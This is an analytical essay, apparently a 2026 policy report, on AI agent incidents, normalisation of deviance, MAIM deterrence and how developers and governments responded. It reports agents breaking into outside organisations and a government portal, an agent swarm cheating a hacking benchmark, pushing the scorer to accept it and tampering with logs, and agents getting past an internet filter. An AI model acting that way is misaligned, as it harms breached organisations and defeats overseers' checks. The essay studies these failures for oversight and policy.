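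Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The breaches began in April, but Anthropic disclosed them only at the end of July. Tests of hacking ability are supposed to stay away from real targets, and these evaluations departed from that standard more than once. If staff didn't notice the breaches until late July, they could not have grown used to them. The case would look much more like NASA's if someone had noticed in April and let similar tests continue. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but not when staff first noticed.

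In June an agent also reached a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. This counts as a repeated departure only if the developer already knew of an earlier one and carried on under the same arrangements. The dates of the incidents don't show whether it did, because a company may discover a June incident after a July one.

### Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face is the best publicly documented incident. OpenAI published a technical report and let outsiders investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

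About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), shared information on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a general way to cheat on a hacking test called ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. Wijk and colleagues report that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

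People at OpenAI had reason to expect this kind of trouble. METR had assessed internal agents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in February and March. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary and so a weak source, the main finding was that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but not ones that would withstand a determined effort to shut them down. Before the attack, OpenAI had probably also seen its long-running model look for ways round restrictions, since its account of that trial, published on 20 July, describes safeguards that must have taken time to build.

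Knowing about a general danger is different from accepting a particular failure. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company concluded only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, four days after Hugging Face had made the breach public. This suggests a serious monitoring failure, but it counts against the idea that OpenAI's managers watched the attack and considered it normal. Thiokol and Marshall, by contrast, had the damaged rings to examine. If OpenAI ran the test without the monitor it had built for its long-running model, it failed to apply a lesson from one project to another.

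The agents' own records contained at least one warning. *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, the copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, quotes an agent that called another agent's conduct malicious and declined to take part. Such a warning is useful only if a person or another system reads it in time.

The start date could change the assessment. OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July, but the version by Wijk and colleagues on Redwood's website gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. If staff saw agents using unauthorised channels in the eleven days before 7 July and let testing continue because no harm had resulted, OpenAI would have met at least the second part of the test. If they learned of the earlier conduct only during the investigation, it would not have met that part.

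Six days was enough time to reconstruct much of the agents' behaviour, but not much time to trace a company's decisions over several months. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the misconduct and whether the planned fixes would address its causes. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed some matters.

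One commenter on LessWrong criticised OpenAI's terms of access as extremely restrictive and wanted a neutral body with the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have. To answer Vaughan's question, investigators would need the equivalent of NASA's waivers and readiness reviews, such as requests to loosen a sandbox, the names of those who approved them and the reasons they gave. The Challenger commission had NASA's records and testimony from the people who had signed them.

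### More failures without lower standards

Incidents can also multiply because companies use agents more. Suppose an agent accesses a system it should not in one run out of 100,000. A developer with 10,000 runs a month would expect one incident every ten months. If it increased its use to a million runs a month, it would expect ten incidents a month, even with the same agents and rules. If its staff could review only 1,000 runs a month, the share they reviewed would fall from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and they would miss most of the additional incidents.

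Some evidence fits the explanation that the old precautions became insufficient as the models improved, even where nobody relaxed them. Outside testers have less time with each model, and Axios reports that models have begun to cheat more in tests and to detect when they are being evaluated. In the same article, Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, says that earlier testing, tighter sandboxes and better monitoring all help, but that it is hard to build a box secure against something much smarter than its builders.

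A developer that once reviewed every run might switch to reviewing a sample because it has too many runs to read. That is reasonable if the sample is large enough to catch rare failures. It becomes normalisation if managers keep the smaller sample mainly because nothing bad has turned up in it. They are then repeating NASA's mistake, and reviewing fewer runs also makes them less likely to find failures.

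The table applies the test to each case on the public evidence.

| Case | Own prior standard | Known, repeated departures without disaster | Standard redefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Firms that trust AI agents | Varies by firm | Plausible | Asserted in general terms |
| OpenAI's public posting | Yes | One known posting | No, OpenAI added safeguards |
| Anthropic's evaluation breaches | Yes | Repeated, but perhaps unnoticed | Not shown |
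| Medicare portal | Probably | Not shown | Not shown |
| Hugging Face | Yes | Related warnings, but no known earlier attack | Not shown |

None of the 2026 incidents meets all three parts. Misconfiguration and late detection explain the Anthropic breaches at least as well as normalisation does, and weak monitoring better explains the Hugging Face incident. This conclusion depends heavily on what the companies have disclosed, and a single memo approving further tests after a known breach could change it.

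Like NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, OpenAI responded after July with a fix aimed at the last failure and carried on, and a related failure followed. But Marshall then waived its launch constraint six times, whereas OpenAI paused work on its most capable models and then tightened its limits on internet access.

The Hugging Face incident was also too public and too alarming for staff to get used to. Normalisation is more likely with faults that seem trivial, such as an agent slightly exceeding its permissions without doing damage. A developer may see hundreds of these, fix the worst and record the rest as minor. To find out whether its tolerance was growing, the developer would have to keep the original rule, count every departure from it and compare the totals across several generations of models.

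## Red lines between rival states over advanced AI

A government worried about a foreign AI developer has no access to the developer's count of its own agents' failures and cannot rewrite its safety framework. The government can draw a red line, a limit backed by a stated response, and hope that the other side stays behind it. This is hard when capabilities grow in small steps, because a rival may be well past the line before anyone agrees that it has crossed.

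### What a red line needs

A red line must meet three conditions to deter a rival state. The state that draws it must be able to tell when the rival has crossed it. The rival must believe that a response will follow. And the response must harm the rival more than crossing the line benefits it.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draws on the deterrence scholar Michael Mazarr to expand these into seven conditions. It separates the ability to respond from the will to do so, since a government may have missiles but not dare to use them. It also requires that a rival be unable to commit the unwanted act without crossing the line.

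The essay's example is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The United States deliberately leaves its response vague, but the red line itself is fairly clear. China could hardly hide an invasion fleet, and it could not conquer the island without attacking it. It would be much harder to tell whether a smaller move, such as seizing an outlying islet, crossed the line.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applied this kind of thinking to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If a state tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, its rivals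 sabotage the project before it succeeds. MAIM therefore relies on the threat of acting first, unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack.

The threat could come from any state able to carry it out, though the authors have the United States and China mainly in mind. Rivals would have reason to act whether or not the project went to plan. If it succeeded, its owner might be able to disarm everyone else, and if its owner lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. The authors arrange the possible responses on a ladder, from mildest to most severe:

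| Rung | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on a developer's messages, buildings and staff devices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, quietly spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to targets unrelated to AI |

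Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could do little to protect its AI projects from sabotage. Burying a data centre might take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still sabotage it. They conclude that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the great powers, whether or not anyone has announced it. To keep it stable, they want states to make the escalation ladder common knowledge, build data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services.

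The paper is less definite about when rivals should act. It says they will strike a "destabilizing" project before it nears completion. Its clearest marker is what it calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out all AI research without people. The paper describes a hypothetical case in which 10,000 copies of an AI system work together, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would fit into a year.

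An appendix also lists expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattack as critical capabilities. OpenAI has since treated its model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity under its own framework, and no government appears to have threatened sabotage over it. A government could have attempted sabotage covertly, but a threat that nobody has made publicly can't have done much to deter OpenAI.

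### The objection from gradual progress

The objection has three premises:

1. No single training run or release marks the crossing.
2. Rivals see little of each other's internal work.
3. No one step seems worth an attack.

If all three hold, a state could pass the line without its rival ever finding a good moment to respond.

In support of the first premise, MIRI argues that the help models give AI researchers grows smoothly. Developers can get closer to automated research without aiming at it, since a model trained to write better software will also be better at building AI. Later training and new tools make the model's abilities even harder to predict. Anthropic, for example, estimates that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research. Full recursion would presumably mean 100 per cent, but neither 40 nor 70 per cent is an obvious point at which to intervene.

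Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) supports the second premise. Satellites and customs records can reveal data centres, chips and roughly how much computation a rival has, but not a better algorithm, a new model design or a way of learning more from the same data. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Intelligence agencies would also have to follow at least a dozen American developers, some of them spread over several sites.

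This premise is too strong if it means that rivals know nothing about each other's progress. Anthropic published its 26 per cent figure itself, and many Chinese companies release their model weights. Arnold considers security at Western developers so lax that China probably has the easier task. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney also expects China to track American progress closely. A rival may therefore have plenty of information and still not know how near the other side is to a recursion.

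Delaney's review also contains the plainest version of the third premise. The United States could add computing capacity and lengthen its training runs gradually, so that China never faced a sudden change that would prompt it to intervene. As in Maass's account of salami tactics, responding to each step would do more harm than it seemed likely to prevent. The Chinese government might consider bombing a data centre to prevent its own overthrow, but it would be unlikely to do so to stop a model from taking over another few per cent of a company's research.

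Of the three writers, only MIRI holds the complete argument. Delaney collects arguments from both sides and does not endorse all of them. Arnold expects progress in rapid spurts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every step is small.

A red line around recursion also fails to cover a risk that Hendrycks and colleagues describe in an earlier chapter of their paper. They warn that people may hand control to AI through many small decisions, each of which saves time or money, until switching the systems off would ruin the economy. Sabotaging a rival's research project would not prevent this.

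### Objections that do not depend on small steps

Some of the doubts about MAIM would remain even if a rival crossed the line in one obvious leap. MIRI and Arnold fear that a recursion could run too fast for anyone to detect it and respond. Progress could still be slow beforehand, so a state might see no reason to act for years and then have only days to do so.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would achieve much. If sabotage ruins a training run, the developer can return to the last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment programme, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the essay describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them. This is weak evidence, because there were few games and the players were guessing about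 an unfamiliar technology. But if sabotage only delays a project, a government that expects superintelligence to give it lasting dominance may carry on anyway. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten things unrelated to AI, at a much greater risk of war.

Monitoring is also difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Until inspections exist, states have to rely on spies. Arnold points out that a spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so the rival can't easily tell monitoring from theft.

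Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the sequence. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent for the whole sequence. The result is sensitive to small changes, since 80 per cent at every step would give 51 per cent. Still, someone can think each step more likely than not, as Delaney does, and think the whole sequence unlikely.

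### The case for vague limits

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), Hendrycks and Khoja answered these critics by arguing that MAIM does have a red line. They say disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs were designing the next generation with no people involved. They add that rivals would have time to act, because most projections have this process taking months or years to produce superintelligence.

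More importantly, they argue that a limit doesn't have to be precise to deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, but no state seems eager to test the limit. Laws often rely on undefined words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. Governments can also clarify their limits as they go. If talking fails, they can use a small act of sabotage to signal that the other side has gone too far.

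These examples involve events that everyone can recognise. Nobody would dispute that a national power grid had gone dark, even if they disagreed about the right response. In a similar example from Delaney, Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but radar shows where the jet is. With gradual automation, the two sides may disagree about whether anything has happened. A vague legal standard works partly because a court eventually decides what was reasonable, but no court could settle whether a foreign laboratory had begun a recursion.

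The ladder of responses is a better answer to the claim that no one step is worth an attack. A government that would never bomb a data centre over a small advance might well tamper with its cooling system. However, the responses that carry the least risk are also the hardest to recognise as warnings. A developer whose chips start failing, for example, may assume they are defective. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who did it. A general fear of sabotage may work that way, but a particular act won't show the victim where the limit is unless the victim notices it, knows roughly who was responsible and connects it with the right part of its programme.

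The reply about what rivals can see relies on inspections that do not yet exist. Calling this circular is too harsh, because ordinary espionage could provide enough information for a first agreement, which might then bring better access. But the security that keeps criminals from stealing model weights also keeps foreign governments from checking what a laboratory is doing. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might logically advise against the highest level of cybersecurity, which is advice few governments would want to give their own companies.

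Hendrycks and Khoja show that deterrence can survive some vagueness, and that a state has options between doing nothing and starting a war. They aim only to slow dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on something more stable. They do not show how a government would recognise when to act if each advance looked much like the last.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, around the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. A cap on total computing power sets a definite threshold, even if states approach it in small steps, and data centres are easier to monitor than research. But better algorithms would let a state do more without exceeding the cap, and everyone would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

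### Striking before the line

A state that fears later steps may also attack too soon. Suppose it thinks there is a probability *q* that its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, which would bring it a loss of *L*. An attack costs it *A* in any case and stops the rival with probability *s*. If it must decide now, attacking is better than waiting when

*q > A/(sL)*

With an *A* of 10, an *s* of 0.5 and an *L* of 100, the state attacks if it puts the danger above 20 per cent. If *L* is 1,000, because the state expects to be destroyed or conquered, the threshold falls to 2 per cent. A state that attacked whenever it correctly estimated the danger at just over 2 per cent would attack needlessly about 49 times in 50.

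The same rule can produce years of inaction followed by a sudden attack. The state tolerates every step while *q* remains below the threshold, then attacks when one more step, no larger than the earlier ones, pushes *q* over it. The rival gets little warning because its earlier steps met no resistance and the new one seems just as harmless to it. A vague limit makes this worse because the rival does not know where the threshold lies, and the state that would act on it may not know either.

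Poor information raises the danger further. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. Each side also knows the other may misjudge it. A government that expects an attack may strike first, and its rival can foresee that too.

A state that can safely wait for better intelligence has less reason to gamble, so the formula overstates the danger when progress is slow. MIRI's doubts about sabotage are another reason not to gamble. If *s* is only 0.05, the threshold for a loss of 1,000 rises from 2 back to 20 per cent. But a government that thought mild sabotage useless might choose a heavier attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing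 their models. They consider this a danger of any race to superintelligence and argue that MAIM's ladder and inspections would reduce it.

History offers only loose parallels. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A strike on American or Chinese data centres would hit a nuclear power, so *A* would be far higher. For now, inaction seems the more likely error, partly because, according to Delaney, many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. If that doubt faded, the risk of an early strike would grow even if American companies kept taking steps of the same size.

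### Reassuring a rival

The leading state can reduce this risk by making its rivals less afraid of what it would do with its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might show that it would not threaten another country's survival, even if powerful AI enabled it to. Suppose the rival in the example above was certain that the United States would use a decisive advantage against it, and so would tolerate only a 2 per cent chance of the United States gaining one. If it came to think such use only 50 per cent likely, it would tolerate a 4 per cent chance. This kind of reassurance suits gradual change because it does not require anyone to identify the step at which progress becomes dangerous.

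Rival states' promises about advanced AI are hard to believe for two reasons. A state may keep its word while it needs the goodwill of others and break it once AI has made it dominant. Its intentions may also change, through an election or because it has the chance to gain great power.

Patell and Guest look for signals that an aggressive state would be unwilling to send. Spending money now does not work, because a state that secretly planned to dominate would have even more to gain from preventing an attack than a peaceful state would, so it would gladly spend the money too. A public promise puts the country's reputation at stake, but a dominant state might not care much about its reputation. Something like escrow is more promising. The United States would hand over valuable assets and get them back only if it kept its promise. But those assets would have to be worth more than world domination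 to a government that wanted it, so this may be impractical too.

A stronger approach would be for developers to build AI systems without the most threatening capabilities, or to train them to refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would need proof that no secret model lacked these limits. Hardware that enforces such limits may take several years to develop. Even a model restricted to ordinary science might help invent a new weapon.

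Patell and Guest recommend combining several imperfect measures, including regular diplomacy and a commitment to sovereignty in the documents that define how AI models should behave. They think this could work if rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible or whether the United States would abuse it, but would be very difficult if rivals were sure of both. Rivals also have reason to distrust promises of restraint, because a state using salami tactics tries to convince others that it will stop soon. A promise that rivals cannot check could make the next step easier.

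### What states have agreed

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable international limits for AI by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. Its suggestions included keeping AI out of nuclear command and banning systems that can copy themselves without human control. It seeks shared prohibitions, whereas MAIM relies on threats between rivals.

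Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. On 23 November 2026, little more than five weeks before it, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The declaration from February's AI summit in India, which 88 countries and international organisations endorsed, relied on voluntary measures (Business Standard, *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems*, 2026).

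A separate appeal in September 2026 came closer to a red line. The leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which 22 political leaders endorsed. They want the UN to explore an institution that would bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal is not binding and does not specify the thresholds, and that the United States and China are not among the signatories.

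After a summit in Washington in late September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

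Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen later that month. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This is a shared limit, but Bessent mentioned no way to check it or consequence for breaking it, so it lacks most of what a red line needs. Reports of the agreement are based largely on one television interview with him. It is also unclear whether officials held the formal exchange on AI that both governments had promised for November.

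The rivalry continued in the week of the summit, when the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The Treasury, Bessent's department, also leads the talks with China.

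The incident channel could prevent one country from attacking the other over an accident. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that the break-in was not deliberate. But as of 17 November, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or how serious an incident had to be for the channel to be used, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. He thought an AI agent's unauthorised access to computer systems in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical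 or economic harm. A steady rise in the share of AI research done by AI would not set off either trigger, and neither government appears to have said publicly how far it would let the other automate AI research.

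## How fast developers and governments have responded, and to what

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work on their most capable models, and the White House signed an accord with six technology companies. Some responses took days, while the laws now coming into force took years. Speed depended partly on what prompted the response and partly on whether anyone already had the authority to act.

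### Why everyone can see a problem and still wait

A developer that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to rivals that don't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer would gain 4 if it and its main rival both slowed down, lose 6 if it slowed down alone, and gain nothing if it carried on. If the chance that the rival slows down is *p*, the expected gain from slowing down is 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 0.6. Two developers that both want to slow down will therefore carry on if each thinks the other is only 50 per cent likely to join in.

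Better information about the rival could solve this, unless carrying on while the rival slowed down were worth more than 4. In that case, each developer would prefer that only the other slow down, and only an enforceable rule would make both do so.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, describes a problem of the first kind. They write that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its best models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. The claim is plausible because a leading model has typically kept its place on Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks, so a six-week delay could use up most of a lead.

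Governments can also attend to only a few subjects at once. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described a less even pace in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They argued that policy on most subjects barely changes for years, because politicians leave it to small circles of officials and interest groups who see it the same way. Then a different view spreads, other committees and agencies get involved, and policy changes greatly in a short time. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium.

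Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examined focusing events, which can start such a burst. A focusing event is sudden, fairly rare and at least potentially harmful, and the public and officials learn of it at almost the same time. For example, Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989, and a new law was in place within 17 months. Birkland also found that an event has less effect if no organised group is ready to use it. A community of scientists and engineers had proposals on earthquakes, but there was largely no such group for hurricanes.

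A steady rise in AI capability is a poor focusing event because it is neither sudden nor visibly harmful. These theories suggest that governments will mostly respond after accidents, but they allow for other causes. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities had almost stopped ordering nuclear reactors, after critics changed how the public and regulators saw the industry.

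### Pauses by developers

OpenAI's decision on Astra is the clearest case of a response to capability. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). No attack by Astra prompted the pause, which counts against the view that developers act only after incidents.

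OpenAI had learned 18 days earlier that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which may have made the company more cautious. Capability findings had already led developers to add safeguards without an incident, for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex in February, but it is harder to say whether such a finding alone would have led to a pause.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and the paused training was meant to prepare the latest models for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra's release began on 3 September, 27 days after the warning about its hacking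 ability.

A second pause followed later that month. On 20 September, an agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and by 25 September had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). That would mean OpenAI took at most five days to announce the wider pause. But the Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites, in which case the response may have taken months.

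OpenAI disclosed the probing of government sites only hours before the pause. If the Medicare portal that an agent reached in June was one of those sites, the public learned of it about three months later.

OpenAI then dropped its plan for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised on 28 September. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. This finding concerned the model's behaviour and came before any public release, so it fits neither of the usual triggers.

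Anthropic's responses were also mixed. After three outside organisations were breached during its tests, the company halted external evaluations of hacking ability and paused riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In November, it announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from that month to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

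Anthropic says the delay freed staff for security work and helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued, which will make up some of the lost time. Other developers have given fewer details. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

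### Investigations, an accord and laws

The Commerce Department's order on Claude Fable 5 was the quickest government action of the year, coming three days after the launch. Officials used existing export powers, so they did not have to wait for Congress.

Congress responded more slowly. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in the second week of September, about eight weeks after Hugging Face disclosed it, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 October the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risk with witnesses from AI labs and former employees, according to KSAT, but a city council has little power over frontier development.

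On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, which suggests that the incident did not prompt it.

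President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It came 17 days after Amodei's call for a slowdown and four days after news of OpenAI's second pause, so no single trigger explains it.

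None of the main laws began as a response to an AI accident. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed a narrower bill, SB 53, exactly a year later. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has its own measure, SB 315.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained powers to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, were due to take effect the same day. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a new law postponed them to 2 December 2027, with a second group following on 2 August 2028. The Commission had argued that the necessary technical standards were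 not ready.

| Trigger | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Capability finding: OpenAI can't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra | Pauses some internal work, 7 Aug 2026 | None apparent |
| Incident: OpenAI learns on 20 July that its agents probably attacked Hugging Face | Two-week pause in some training, announced 18 Aug | 29 days at most |
| Incident: an agent gets past an internet filter, 20 Sep | Wider pause, by 25 Sep | 5 days at most |
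| Incident: OpenAI's agents probe US government sites, summer 2026 | OpenAI discloses it, by 25 Sep | Possibly 3 months |
| Neither: GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its authority in tests | OpenAI shelves the release, reported 28 Sep | Not public |
| Incident: Anthropic's models breach three organisations, from April | Halts external hacking evaluations, described 31 Aug | Up to 5 months from first breach |
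| Neither: Anthropic raises its safety standard | Moves pretraining from November to January | No dated trigger |
| Neither: researchers bypass Fable 5's safeguards after its launch on 9 June | Commerce Department order, 12 June | 3 days at most |
| Incident: Hugging Face reports the breach, 16 July | Senate inquiry, by 11 Sep | About 8 weeks |
| Neither: no public trigger | FTC investigation, confirmed 30 Sep | Not public |
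| Neither: no single trigger | White House accord, 29 Sep | 75 days after Hugging Face's report |
| Neither: veto of SB 1047, Sep 2024 | SB 53 takes effect, 1 Jan 2026 | 15 months |
| Neither: New York passes the RAISE Act, June 2025 | Act takes effect, 1 Jan 2027 | About 18 months |
| Neither: Commission proposes the AI Act, April 2021 | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models, 2 Aug 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
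| Neither: technical standards run late | EU postpones high-risk duties | 16 months added |

Five of the fifteen triggers in the table were incidents, and one was a capability finding. The fast responses came from companies controlling their own models or from officials using powers they already had. Legislatures need far longer than companies do, whatever the trigger, so the table can't show how much incidents speed up a response. It also lists only triggers that someone responded to, so it omits capability gains that everyone ignored, and there may have been many.

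The events of 2026 do resemble a burst of attention. Those involving Hugging Face and the government sites came within about ten weeks, as did the warnings from company leaders, and the accord followed. But no federal law had resulted by early December.

### How far capability moves during a delay

METR's time horizon can be used to compare these delays with AI progress. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If the horizon doubles every *D* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*) during a delay of *T* days.

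METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put *D* at 89 days since 2024 and about seven months since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months, and the UK AI Security Institute found a similar rate for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time.

| Delay | Doubling in 89 days | Doubling in 4 months | Doubling in 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.12-fold | 1.08-fold | 1.05-fold |
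| 6 weeks | 1.4-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.15-fold |
| 75 days, from Hugging Face's report to the accord | 1.8-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 16 months, the EU's postponement | 44-fold | 16-fold | 5-fold |

At the four-month rate, if a model could manage a 16-hour task when the European duties were first due, its successor could manage a 256-hour task, or more than six working weeks, by the time the duties apply. The wide range in the last row shows how much depends on the trend, which may not hold. METR already considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the pauses themselves might slow progress.

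Task length is not a measure of risk. A model that can work for six weeks might be no more likely to discriminate between job applicants, the kind of harm the postponed duties address. Longer tasks probably matter more for hacking, where persistence helps an attacker. The 16-fold figure shows how far the technology may advance during a 16-month delay to part of the law, but the EU did not postpone its rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

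### Amodei's two essays

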